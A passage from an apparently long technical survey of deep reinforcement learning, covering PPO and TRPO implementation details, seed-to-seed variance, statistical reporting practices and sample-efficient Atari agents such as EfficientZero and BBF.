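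The average KL divergence stayed within the limit that TRPO used, but it also depended on the code. Without the optimizations, it rose slowly during training, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell, as expected when the learning rate shrinks towards zero. How far PPO's policy moves in a round therefore depends heavily on how the program optimizes the objective, as well as on the objective itself.

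Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, went further and claimed that TRPO is the better algorithm. They gave both algorithms the code-level optimizations and generalised advantage estimation, then trained them for 10 million steps with five runs per task:

| Task | TRPO | PPO | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,979 | 2,051 | 2,361 |
| Walker2d | 4,473 | 1,490 | 4,834 |
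| HalfCheetah | 3,751 | 2,041 | 4,172 |
| Ant | 4,682 | 59 | 5,211 |
| Humanoid | 4,414 | 529 | 3,234 |
| Humanoid Standup | 149,847 | 97,223 | 155,261 |

TRPO scored higher than PPO on five of the six tasks, and its deficit on Hopper is well within the noise. The length of the runs matters. On Ant, both algorithms had reached about 1,000 points after a million steps, the usual length of a benchmark run, but TRPO then kept improving while PPO's score collapsed.

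However, this version of PPO seems unusually weak. It scored 1,490 on Walker2d after 10 million steps, whereas the 2017 version reached 3,000 or more after one million. Settings chosen for short runs may not suit long ones. The experiment shows that PPO can deteriorate with continued training, but the size of TRPO's lead may be exaggerated.

Mirror descent, Tomar and colleagues' own method, subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new and old policies, and uses neither clipping nor a hard constraint. The penalty starts weak and grows without bound towards the end of training, so the late updates become very small, much as they do with an annealed learning rate. The method takes ten gradient steps on each batch. With only one step it would reduce to the plain policy gradient, because the penalty has zero slope where the two policies are equal. PPO's first step also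 reduces to the plain policy gradient.

Mirror descent beat PPO on all six tasks and TRPO on five, though often by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Keeping successive policies close seems to help, but there are several ways to do it, and TRPO's computationally demanding constraint is not essential.

### How good are the gradients?

The theory behind PPO and TRPO assumes that each update roughly follows the true policy gradient, the one that unlimited data would give. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), by much of the same team as the code-level study, found that the gradient estimates used in practice correlate poorly with the true gradient. According to a summary of that work in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), successive estimates also agreed poorly with each other, and their quality fell as training went on and as the tasks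 got harder.

This is less surprising given that a typical policy network for Hopper has 5,123 parameters, and PPO usually records 2,048 steps, many of them nearly identical, before each round of updates.

The critic's predictions were often far from the true values, and subtracting them made the advantage estimates only slightly less noisy than they were with no baseline. The surrogate objective often failed to match the real rewards around the current policy, so raising it does not necessarily raise the return.

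The agents do learn, so many poor steps must add up to progress. That may be why so many of the code-level optimizations concern the size of the steps or the scale of the numbers used to compute them. A sensible step size helps a lot when the direction of each step is unreliable.

### A quarter of a million agents

Four optimizations tested on two tasks are a small sample of the choices in such a program. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 choices as switches in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks.

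Changing one design choice at a time can be misleading because, for example, the best learning rate depends on the minibatch size. Varying every choice at random also failed, because at least one bad setting almost always prevented learning. The team therefore varied one group of related choices at random and kept the rest close to OpenAI's defaults. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is about what a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group. The scores average performance over the whole run, so agents that learn quickly score higher.

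Of the policy objectives tested, PPO's clipped objective was the best on four of the five tasks and among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, probably because it is unsuited to several passes over the same data. TRPO was not included in the comparison, so these results do not contradict its good performance elsewhere. Differences in tuning probably explain part of the contrast with the unclipped PPO of Engstrom and colleagues. A thorough search can find settings that work without clipping, but clipping makes good settings easier to find in a modest search.

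The most surprising finding was how much the initial policy affected performance. Making the initial weights of the last policy layer 100 times smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66% with no other change. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 for the torques worked best on every task except Hopper. Papers rarely mention either choice.

Some of OpenAI's other additions fared worse:

- Observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper.
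- Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but did significant harm on Walker2d.
- Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold.
- Annealing the learning rate gave 15% on Ant and very little elsewhere.
- Normalising the advantages within each minibatch made little difference.

Other experiments conflict with the last two results. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, trained PPO on six tasks from another benchmark, DeepMind's Control Suite, with ten seeds each. On some tasks, PPO learned nothing unless it had both annealing and advantage normalisation. Their measurements of the KL divergence suggest that the two fix different problems. Annealing lowered the average divergence but left occasional spikes. Advantage normalisation removed those spikes, though the average stayed high when it was used without annealing.

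Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the same two techniques in a program that already had good settings for nearly everything else, so there was less left to improve. An ablation measures what a part adds to one system, so the same part can look essential in one study and useless in another.

A complete account of PPO must include even smaller details. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reconstructs OpenAI's program from its revision history. Thirteen of the details apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to continuous control, five to networks with memory, and one to actions made up of several separate choices.

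Some of these details are easy to justify. Atari pixels run from 0 to 255, and dividing them by 255 prevents the first update from changing the policy drastically. Others have no known rationale. For example, the program presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it, and nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where this step came from. At least one detail is arguably a mistake. When an episode reaches its time limit, the program treats it as if the task had ended, so the critic's target leaves out all later rewards. The reconstruction keeps this behaviour to reproduce the original results, and its scores closely match those of OpenAI's program.

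### Q-learning without replay or a target network

DQN's two best-known parts, experience replay and the target network, look much more necessary. In DeepMind's 2015 ablation, an agent with neither learned almost nothing in Breakout, but the experiment did not test replacements for them.

The ICLR Blog Track article suggested that collecting data from several copies of the environment at once, as PPO does, could substitute for replay. The copies are at different points in different games, so their experience should be nearly uncorrelated, which is one of the main things a replay memory provides. Removing the memory also saves a lot of space, since a memory of a million transitions can take 32 gigabytes.

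*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced an algorithm of this kind, the parallelised Q-network (PQN). It runs many environments in parallel and learns from the data they have just produced, without a replay memory or a second network. Two other changes keep it stable.

PQN uses layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer so that, for any input, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This bounds the hidden units, so a Q-value can grow without limit only if the weights of the last layer do. PQN also penalises large weights where necessary.

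The second change is to bootstrap less. DQN's target contains one real reward and then an estimate, whereas PQN can use the λ-return, which blends in the rewards that actually followed:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda\, G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

At λ = 0 this is DQN's usual target, and at λ = 1 it is the full return. In the earlier example, a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a best next Q-value of 3.5 gave a target of 4.465. If the return from the next step turned out to be only 2.0, the estimate of 3.5 was too high, and setting λ = 0.5 lowers the target to 1 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 3.5), or about 3.72.

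These changes weaken each part of the deadly triad. Layer normalisation constrains the network, the λ-return reduces bootstrapping, and fresh data is much closer to the current policy than replayed data. The result also fits the experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, in which the best of 336 DQN variants used ten-step targets and no target network.

PQN trains stably on Atari under these conditions, and training can run entirely on a GPU. Its main settings are the number of environments, the learning rate, the exploration rate and λ. *Hadamax Encoding* builds a stronger Atari agent by changing the part of PQN's network that processes the screen.

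The method needs many copies of the environment, which a simulator can easily provide but a laboratory with one robot cannot. In such a laboratory, a replay memory remains the obvious way to get varied data. Replay also lets the agent learn from each transition many times. Replay and target networks are therefore good solutions to DQN's stability problem, but not the only ones.

### Are good defaults a contribution?

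One can accept most of this and still think PPO deserved its success, because people who use it want a program that works and care little which line of code is responsible. In the comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO came first on Walker2d and Hopper with OpenAI's default code-level settings, even though a search had chosen the settings for two of its rivals. The ICLR Blog Track article also argues that clipping is worth keeping because it performs about as well as TRPO's objective and needs much less computation.

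Attempts to improve on a well-tuned PPO support this defence. Tan and colleagues rescaled the whole update from each round, but got gains only by choosing the scale separately for each task. The best scale ranged from 0.5 to 2.3, and no single scale gave a significant gain across a whole group of tasks.

The defence is a convincing case for using PPO, but it doesn't support the original explanation of why PPO beat TRPO. OpenAI's default settings mainly suit small networks and runs of about a million steps, and they don't always carry over to other algorithms. Rao and colleagues found that normalising the observations helped TRPO but hurt TD3.

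PPO shows a similar limit with deeper networks. Xie and colleagues trained it on six MuJoCo tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers. The seven-layer networks scored worse on every task, and on one the average return fell from 5,323 to 1,003. The researchers also measured the average distance of each batch's ratios from 1. In the worst batch of the run, this distance was about 0.2 on four of the tasks with three layers, and more than 100 on all six with seven layers.

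Their alternative, simple policy optimization, replaces clipping with a penalty:

$$\rho \hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

The new method's objective is highest when the ratio ρ is 1 + ε for a good action and 1 − ε for a bad one, so the gradient pushes the ratio back if it moves past that value. With seven-layer networks, the ratio's average deviation from 1 stayed below 0.2, and the new method beat PPO on all six tasks. With three-layer networks, each method did better on three tasks.

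Xie and colleagues changed no other settings when they added layers, so PPO might have worked with a smaller learning rate. Even so, a method that still works with more layers and no retuning has a practical advantage.

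## Why do repeated runs of the same algorithm give different results?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test gave p = 0.0016, which means that two groups of runs from the same source would differ at least this much about once in 600 tries.

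The p-value needs some caution. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a large difference by chance. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often such false alarms happen with DDPG, an off-policy relative of DQN for continuous actions. When they compared five runs with five more runs of the same program, they got p = 0.031, which many papers would report as a real difference. They then drew random pairs of groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group, the false alarm rate was slightly above the intended 5% for Welch's t-test (a common test for comparing two averages) and about 10% for a test based on resampling. False alarms are therefore occasional, but a field that publishes hundreds of comparisons will publish many of them. Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed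 used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

### Code, network size and reward scale

Henderson and colleagues also varied things that papers often leave out. They ran three programs that all implement TRPO, with the same settings, five runs each and two million steps per run. The average final scores were:

| Program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
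| rllab, a research library | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

A new method that scored 2,000 on Hopper would beat rllab's implementation of TRPO by about 700 points but trail OpenAI's implementation by about 800. Whether the method looks like an improvement could therefore depend on which implementation it is compared with.

Network size mattered just as much. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's usual policy network, which has two layers of 64 units, with one that has layers of 400 and 300 units, the score fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah. The average KL divergence of the updates was 33.5 times higher with the larger network, so PPO's clipping did not keep each new policy close to the previous one. The researchers suggest that a different learning rate or clip range might have compensated. But the larger network raised DDPG's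 score on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579, so comparing algorithms with the same network size can be unfair to some of them.

Changing the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, had opposite effects in PPO's two networks. Switching the policy network from tanh to ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, raised the HalfCheetah score from 2,201 to 2,971, while making the same switch in the critic instead lowered it to 1,288.

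Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant scales every return equally, so the best policy stays the same. But when Henderson and colleagues did this with DDPG on HalfCheetah, it failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01, and adding layer normalisation changed which constants worked. The sensitivity comes from training a neural network on very small or very large numbers, which PPO's reward scaling was meant to prevent.

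### What the average hides

Five runs are too few to show how scores are distributed. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, training PPO for 10 million steps per run and SAC for 1 million. Each run's score was its average return over all training episodes. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Some of the others were lopsided, and some had two peaks.

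Two peaks cause the most trouble. On pendulum swing-up, where the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. Suppose for simplicity that every failed run scores 0 and every other run scores 800. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is

$$800 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 367$$

Reporting the mean plus or minus one standard deviation would give a range from 193 to 927, which excludes all the failures and extends above the highest score. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in their real data, where the range excluded the cluster of runs near zero.

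Many papers report a confidence interval for the mean instead. It shows how precisely the mean is estimated, and it shrinks as the number of runs n grows, because the uncertainty in the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 100 runs, the example gives a 95% interval from about 488 to 632, although no run scored near that range. With 400 runs the interval would be half as wide, but each training run would still have a 30% chance of failing.

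With a 30% failure rate, all five seeds succeed 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and all three succeed 34% of the time. This is what a five-seed experiment would find in the example:

| Failed runs out of five | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 800 |
| 1 | 36% | 640 |
| 2 | 31% | 480 |
| 3 or more | 16% | 320 or less |

Two honest research groups could easily report 800 and 480 for the same program. If about 30% of runs fail, a group needs nine seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and if only 5% fail, it needs 59.

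To measure spread, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the task's full score range. In the example, the gap runs from 0 to 800, so it includes the failures. They also plot each run's learning curve and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because an average curve can have a shape that no single run had. On 21 tasks where all the algorithms learned something, the spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for the model-based TD-MPC. In their tests on ordinary image classification, the spread was at most 5%. Normalising the outputs of the network's layers narrowed PPO's spread but left SAC's mostly unchanged.

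Over 100 runs of each algorithm on five Atari games, the spread in scores was similar, at 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow, so Rainbow's improvements did little to make training more consistent. Relative to its scores, however, Rainbow is steadier, because its median was 57% of the range and DQN's was 23%. Rainbow's 5th-percentile score, averaged over the games, was 49%, while DQN's 95th-percentile score was 28%. A few runs are therefore enough to rank these two algorithms, but would be far too few to tell Rainbow from a variant that is 5% better.

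### Where the randomness comes from

A seed controls several random processes at once. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of DQN in which every run gave exactly the same result. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, training five agents on Breakout for 20 million steps in each case:

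| What differed between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 0 |
| Order of arithmetic on the graphics chip | 127 | 16 |
| Random exploratory actions | 127 | 21 |
| Initial weights | 109 | 47 |
| Which transitions replay sampled | 133 | 9 |
| Random repeats of the previous action by the game | 29 | 11 |

The result for the graphics chip is the most surprising because nothing in the algorithm was random. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit of the sum. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary from run to run. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it took tens of thousands of steps for the rounding errors to change one of the agent's actions. After that, the agents in different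 runs saw different screens, stored different transitions and learned from different data, so they kept diverging. Supervised learning has the same rounding errors, but its training data do not depend on what the network has learned.

The order of the sources in the table is uncertain because a standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate. Replay sampling had the smallest spread in final scores but the largest when Nagarajan and colleagues used each run's best score, because one agent once scored over 200. In their study, each source alone was still enough to make runs diverge. Even the fully deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines with different graphics chips and software versions.

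### Tuning and choosing what to report

Researchers add variation of their own when they tune an algorithm. Henderson and colleagues found that papers often used different settings for the same algorithm and did not report the range they had tried. Trying more settings also raises the best score by luck alone. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that are all equally good, runs each three times and reports the best average. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ/√3, and the largest of ten such averages will be about 1.54 times that above the true value:

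$$1.54 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.89\,\sigma$$

For DDPG on HalfCheetah, Colas and colleagues measured a mean score of 3,523 and a standard deviation of 1,341. With that much variation, if ten equally good settings were each run on three seeds, the best average would be expected to exceed the true mean by about 1,190 points, or a third of the score, by chance alone. A baseline run once at its default settings gets no such gain. The same effect inflates DQN's targets, because they use the maximum of noisy value estimates. Rerunning the chosen setting on new seeds removes the selection bias, as Mania and colleagues did when they tested random search on 100 fresh seeds.

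Results also depend on which policy is reported, because a policy often gets better and worse several times during a single run. In the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, the agents with different initial weights averaged 131 at their best and 109 at the end. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found that both common choices, the last policy and the best of those tested periodically, can differ considerably from the best policy the run produced. It recommends a separate validation stage with a fixed computing budget.

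Mixing the two scoring conventions can reverse a ranking. CURL, an Atari agent, had reported a higher median score than DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data, but CURL's score used a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues scored DER the same way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), it came out far above CURL's published result.

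### Libraries that disagree

Most researchers take PPO from a library. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. To test that assumption, they ran PPO from five popular libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs beat the human reference with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines, but fewer than 15% did with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their result to a misleading code example in their repository, so the algorithm may be fine, but the people who copied the example got the weak agent.

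The three better libraries performed about equally overall, but their scores differed significantly on nine games. Some of those differences are probably luck. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if the libraries were identical. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a standard correction that Colas and colleagues recommend, leaves four games:

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with 30-minute limit |
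|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,535 | 9,654 |

Hundal and colleagues found that Baselines let games run past the limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, that the other two libraries set. Adding the limit removed the differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. The missing limit probably also explains PPO's published score of 2.3 million on Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues had dismissed as a mistake. The cause of the gap on Chopper Command remains unclear. Differences in how the programs clip and average gradients did not matter. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two other possible causes, the treatment of time limits and value clipping.

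Five DQN implementations also gave clearly different learning curves on three games. One filled the missing frames at the start of a game with copied frames and another with zeros, and they started reducing the rate of random actions at different times.

Hundal and colleagues repeated a 2017 study of DDPG by Riashat Islam and colleagues using a different library. The original study had recommended a particular network size, reward scale and batch size. The repeat confirmed only the batch size and found no clear winner for the other two. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the choice of library flipped two of the three results. That conclusion is too strong, because five runs on one task are weak evidence that the settings are equal. For DDPG on the same task, Colas and colleagues calculated that five runs per group would miss a difference of nearly 1,400 points about half the time. The original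 recommendations may also have been false positives, and both studies would have needed more runs to tell.

### How many runs are enough

Power analysis estimates the number of runs before the experiment starts. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two algorithms and Δ is the difference worth detecting, the number of runs of each algorithm is roughly

$$n \approx 6.2 \times \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{\Delta^2}$$

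The constant 6.2 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in the expected direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that adds noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network weights. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905 and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, but the difference was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.1). The formula gives about nine runs of each version. Their more exact calculation gave a 51% chance of missing a difference of this size with five runs of each and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

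The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision required. Detecting a 10% improvement over the weaker version, about 350 points, would take nearly 140 runs of each version. Published improvements are often 10% or less.

The calculation also depends on standard deviations, which researchers usually estimate from a few pilot runs. Estimates from five runs tend to be too low, sometimes by a lot. In one example, a 40% underestimate led to a plan for 7 runs when the experiment needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, a significance threshold stricter than 5%, and more runs than the formula gives.

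Following that advice takes a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, at the standard 200 million frames per run, take more than 1,000 days on one graphics chip. The 20 pilot runs alone would take over 4,000 days.

### Pooling runs across games

Agarwal and colleagues looked for statistics that make better use of a few runs. They trained five agents 100 times each on a small version of the Atari benchmark, with 26 games and 100,000 steps per game, and then drew smaller samples to see what a typical paper would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that estimating it precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement using medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

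"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean instead of the mean or median. It pools every run on every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. A few enormous scores can dominate the mean but not the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean also uses far more of the data than the median, which does not change even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games.

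A bootstrap, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping in DQN's targets, can estimate the uncertainty in a statistic computed from ten runs per game. A program draws ten runs at random for each game from the ten available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In tests with ten runs per game, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow.

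Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. This does not conflict with the recommendation to use it from Agarwal and colleagues, who resample hundreds of scores from many tasks. Colas and colleagues compare algorithms on one task, where five runs give only five scores to resample.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results, many claims became doubtful:

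- On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to improve on.
- On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, one agent had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating a rival it had claimed to beat, on a randomly chosen game.
- On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for distributional DQN and for plain DQN with a newer optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) overlapped heavily, although the published gap was large.

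Rainbow's original results came from a single run per game. Later runs have confirmed its lead over DQN, but the small differences between Rainbow and other variants are much less certain.

The interquartile mean has a weakness when researchers apply it to one task, because it can remove the failures. In the pendulum example, with 100 runs of which 30 score 0, dropping the lowest 25 leaves only five failures among the middle 50 runs, and the result is 720 instead of the true mean of 560. If 25 runs had failed, the result would be 800, the same as for an algorithm that never fails. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the statistic in this way, dropping a quarter of the runs at each end at every point of the learning curve. With three seeds, according to *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023),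 the formula is

$$\frac{0.25 R_1 + R_2 + 0.25 R_3}{1.5}$$

with the returns in order of size. The middle run then gets two thirds of the weight, so scores of 0, 800 and 800 average 667 instead of 533. Someone deciding whether to train an agent once, on a real task, would learn more from the 5th percentile.

### Repeatable simulators and tasks with known answers

Another approach is to remove the accidental randomness. Robotics researchers often use a simulator called Gazebo, which normally runs as a separate program from the policy and exchanges messages with it. The delay varies, so an action may take effect a few physics steps late in one run and on time in another. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, put the simulator and the learning environment in one process, so each action takes effect at the next physics step. They trained PPO to make a simulated drone hover. Five runs with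 the same seed produced identical networks and a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean.

Exact repeats are useful for finding bugs, because any change in the result must come from a change in the code or the machine. They don't measure how reliable an algorithm is, since a lucky run can be repeated as exactly as an ordinary one. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

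More runs do not show how close a score is to the best possible return, which is unknown on most benchmarks. The winner of a comparison may therefore still be far from optimal. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, build tasks with a known optimum by choosing the optimal values first and then working out what physics would make them optimal.

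A one-dimensional case shows how it works. Let the cost of each step be s² + a², where s is the state and a the action, and let γ = 0.9. The designer wants the lowest possible total cost from state s to be 2s². If the next state is f(s) + a, the Bellman equation holds when f(s) = 1.247s, so without any action the state grows by about 25% per step. The best action is then a = −0.802s, which moves the state to 0.445s. The costs add up as they should:

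$$s^2 + 0.643\,s^2 + 0.9 \times 2 \times (0.445\,s)^2 \approx 2\,s^2$$

A learner that brings the state to zero in a single step, with a = −1.247s, incurs a penalty of 2.56s², 28% more than the optimum, even though it looks impressive. An ordinary benchmark would only show how it compares with other learners. Adding random noise to the next state raises the penalty by a constant but does not change the best action. The team's evaluation also uses the same noise sequences for every policy, so differences between policies are not due to easier conditions.

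Ibrahim and colleagues build larger tasks of this kind modelled on robot arms and wheeled vehicles. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks where the best action switches abruptly and to tasks where the agent observes only part of the state. Because the physics has to satisfy the equations, it only resembles a real machine's, and success on these tasks does not show that an algorithm will cope with camera images or a slipping cube. The tasks are best suited to diagnosis, such as checking whether a learner's very consistent scores are good or poor.

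### What recent papers do

Reporting practice has improved unevenly. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that three to ten runs were usual, and five remains common. Hundal and colleagues used five runs per game with bootstrap intervals, which is reasonable for 56 games. Haridevan and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of five runs. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* follows the newer advice more closely, reporting interquartile means, intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples and a test of the differences between methods. Tanaka and Mahmood argue that such papers now report the uncertainty in their averages more carefully but still neglect the variation between runs on a single task.

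Where simulation is fast, researchers can do far more runs, such as the 64 seeds per task that Tan and colleagues used. But nobody will repeat the months of training behind OpenAI's robot hand a hundred times. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their percentiles need many runs, but argue that with only five, plotting every curve is still better than drawing a shaded band around the mean. Agarwal and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the scores of all individual runs, which takes almost no extra effort and lets others pool the results later.

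## How much experience do these methods need, and why is it hard to use less?

Reliable comparisons need many repeat runs, and each run already takes a great deal of play. Atari games produce 60 frames a second, so a training budget in frames converts directly into playing time:

| Frames | Decisions | Playing time | What this budget has bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 100,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes | The small-data benchmark, known as Atari 100K |
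| 10 million | 2.5 million | 46 hours | A common mid-sized test |
| 18 million | 4.5 million | 83 hours | Rainbow reaches a median of 100% of the human reference |
| 70 million | 17.5 million | 13.5 days | Distributional DQN reaches the same median |
| 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days | The 2015 DQN, still short of it |
| 78 billion | 19.5 billion | 41 years | Agent57 passes the human on every game |

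*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) gives the figures for Rainbow and the two older agents, and points out that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. Learning to control simulated robots does not take much less experience. Irpan reports that the usual MuJoCo tasks take 100,000 to 10 million steps, even though the agent receives exact positions and speeds rather than images. On Hopper, 10 million steps amount to 22 hours of simulated time.

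Algorithms differ widely in how well they perform after the same amount of experience. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports mean human-normalised scores after 10 million frames of 25% for DQN, 108% for Rainbow, 374% for the model-based DreamerV3 and −9% for PPO, which is worse than random play. PPO was not designed to learn from little experience, but its score still looks suspicious because all ten of its runs on Atlantis ended with exactly 2,000 points, which suggests that the policies had got stuck or that the settings were a poor match.

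### Why PPO discards its data and DQN keeps it

A transition in DQN's memory records how the game responded to an action, and that record remains valid regardless of which policy chose the action. When DQN samples the transition a million steps later, it computes a new target from its current estimates, so even old transitions provide up-to-date targets.

PPO's advantage estimates go out of date because they are relative to the policy that collected the data. An action that was above average for a weak policy may be below average for a stronger one. The ratio between the current and old policies' action probabilities also drifts. If the old policy chose an action 5% of the time and the current one chooses it 50% of the time, the ratio is 10. If the advantage is positive, clipping then sets the gradient to zero and the policy learns nothing from that sample. Reweighting whole sequences of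 old actions does not help much either. If the new policy makes each of 20 recorded actions 20% more likely, the whole sequence becomes 38 times more likely (1.2^20), so a few sequences would dominate the average.

The replay ratio, the number of gradient steps per decision, measures how much an off-policy agent reuses its data. The 2015 DQN took one gradient step for every four decisions, a ratio of 0.25. Each gradient step used 32 transitions, so the agent used each transition about eight times.

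A multi-step target computed from old data still depends on the policy that gathered the data, because it adds up several real rewards that followed from that policy's actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *EfficientZero V2* that this does the most harm when data is scarce, because the policy changes drastically within a few thousand steps. Their agent has a learned model of the game, so it can start from an old state, simulate what the current policy would do, and average the resulting estimates.

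### Two hours of Atari

In 2020, Kaiser and colleagues proposed the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games. That is about as much practice as the professional tester had before DeepMind recorded the human scores.

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on average under this limit. It turns the screen into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next state and the reward for each action. A tree search through these predictions chooses the action and supplies training targets for the policy and value networks. Another loss trains each predicted state to match the one computed from the screen that actually followed, so the agent learns from every step, even when the reward is zero. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean of 190% and a median of 116%. With 500 times as much data, DQN had a mean of 220%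 and a median of 96% on the same games.

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached a similar level without a model of the game. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, started from an agent descended from Rainbow and made several changes:

- A 15-layer network, four times as wide as usual, replaces DQN's three convolutional layers.
- The replay ratio is 8, which is 32 times DQN's. With minibatches of 32, the agent uses each transition about 256 times.
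- The program partly resets the network's weights every 40,000 gradient steps.
- After each reset, the targets shrink from ten steps of real rewards to three, and the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. Early targets therefore spread rewards quickly, and later ones are more accurate and look further ahead.
- Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero, limits overfitting.

BBF also inherited a side task, which is to predict its own internal representation of future screens. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the components one at a time, performance dropped sharply without the side task or without the resets. Enlarging the older agent's network without making the other changes caused its scores to collapse.

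The table shows the main results since then. The last column counts the games, out of 26, on which the agent beat the human.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 190% | 116% | 102% | 14 |
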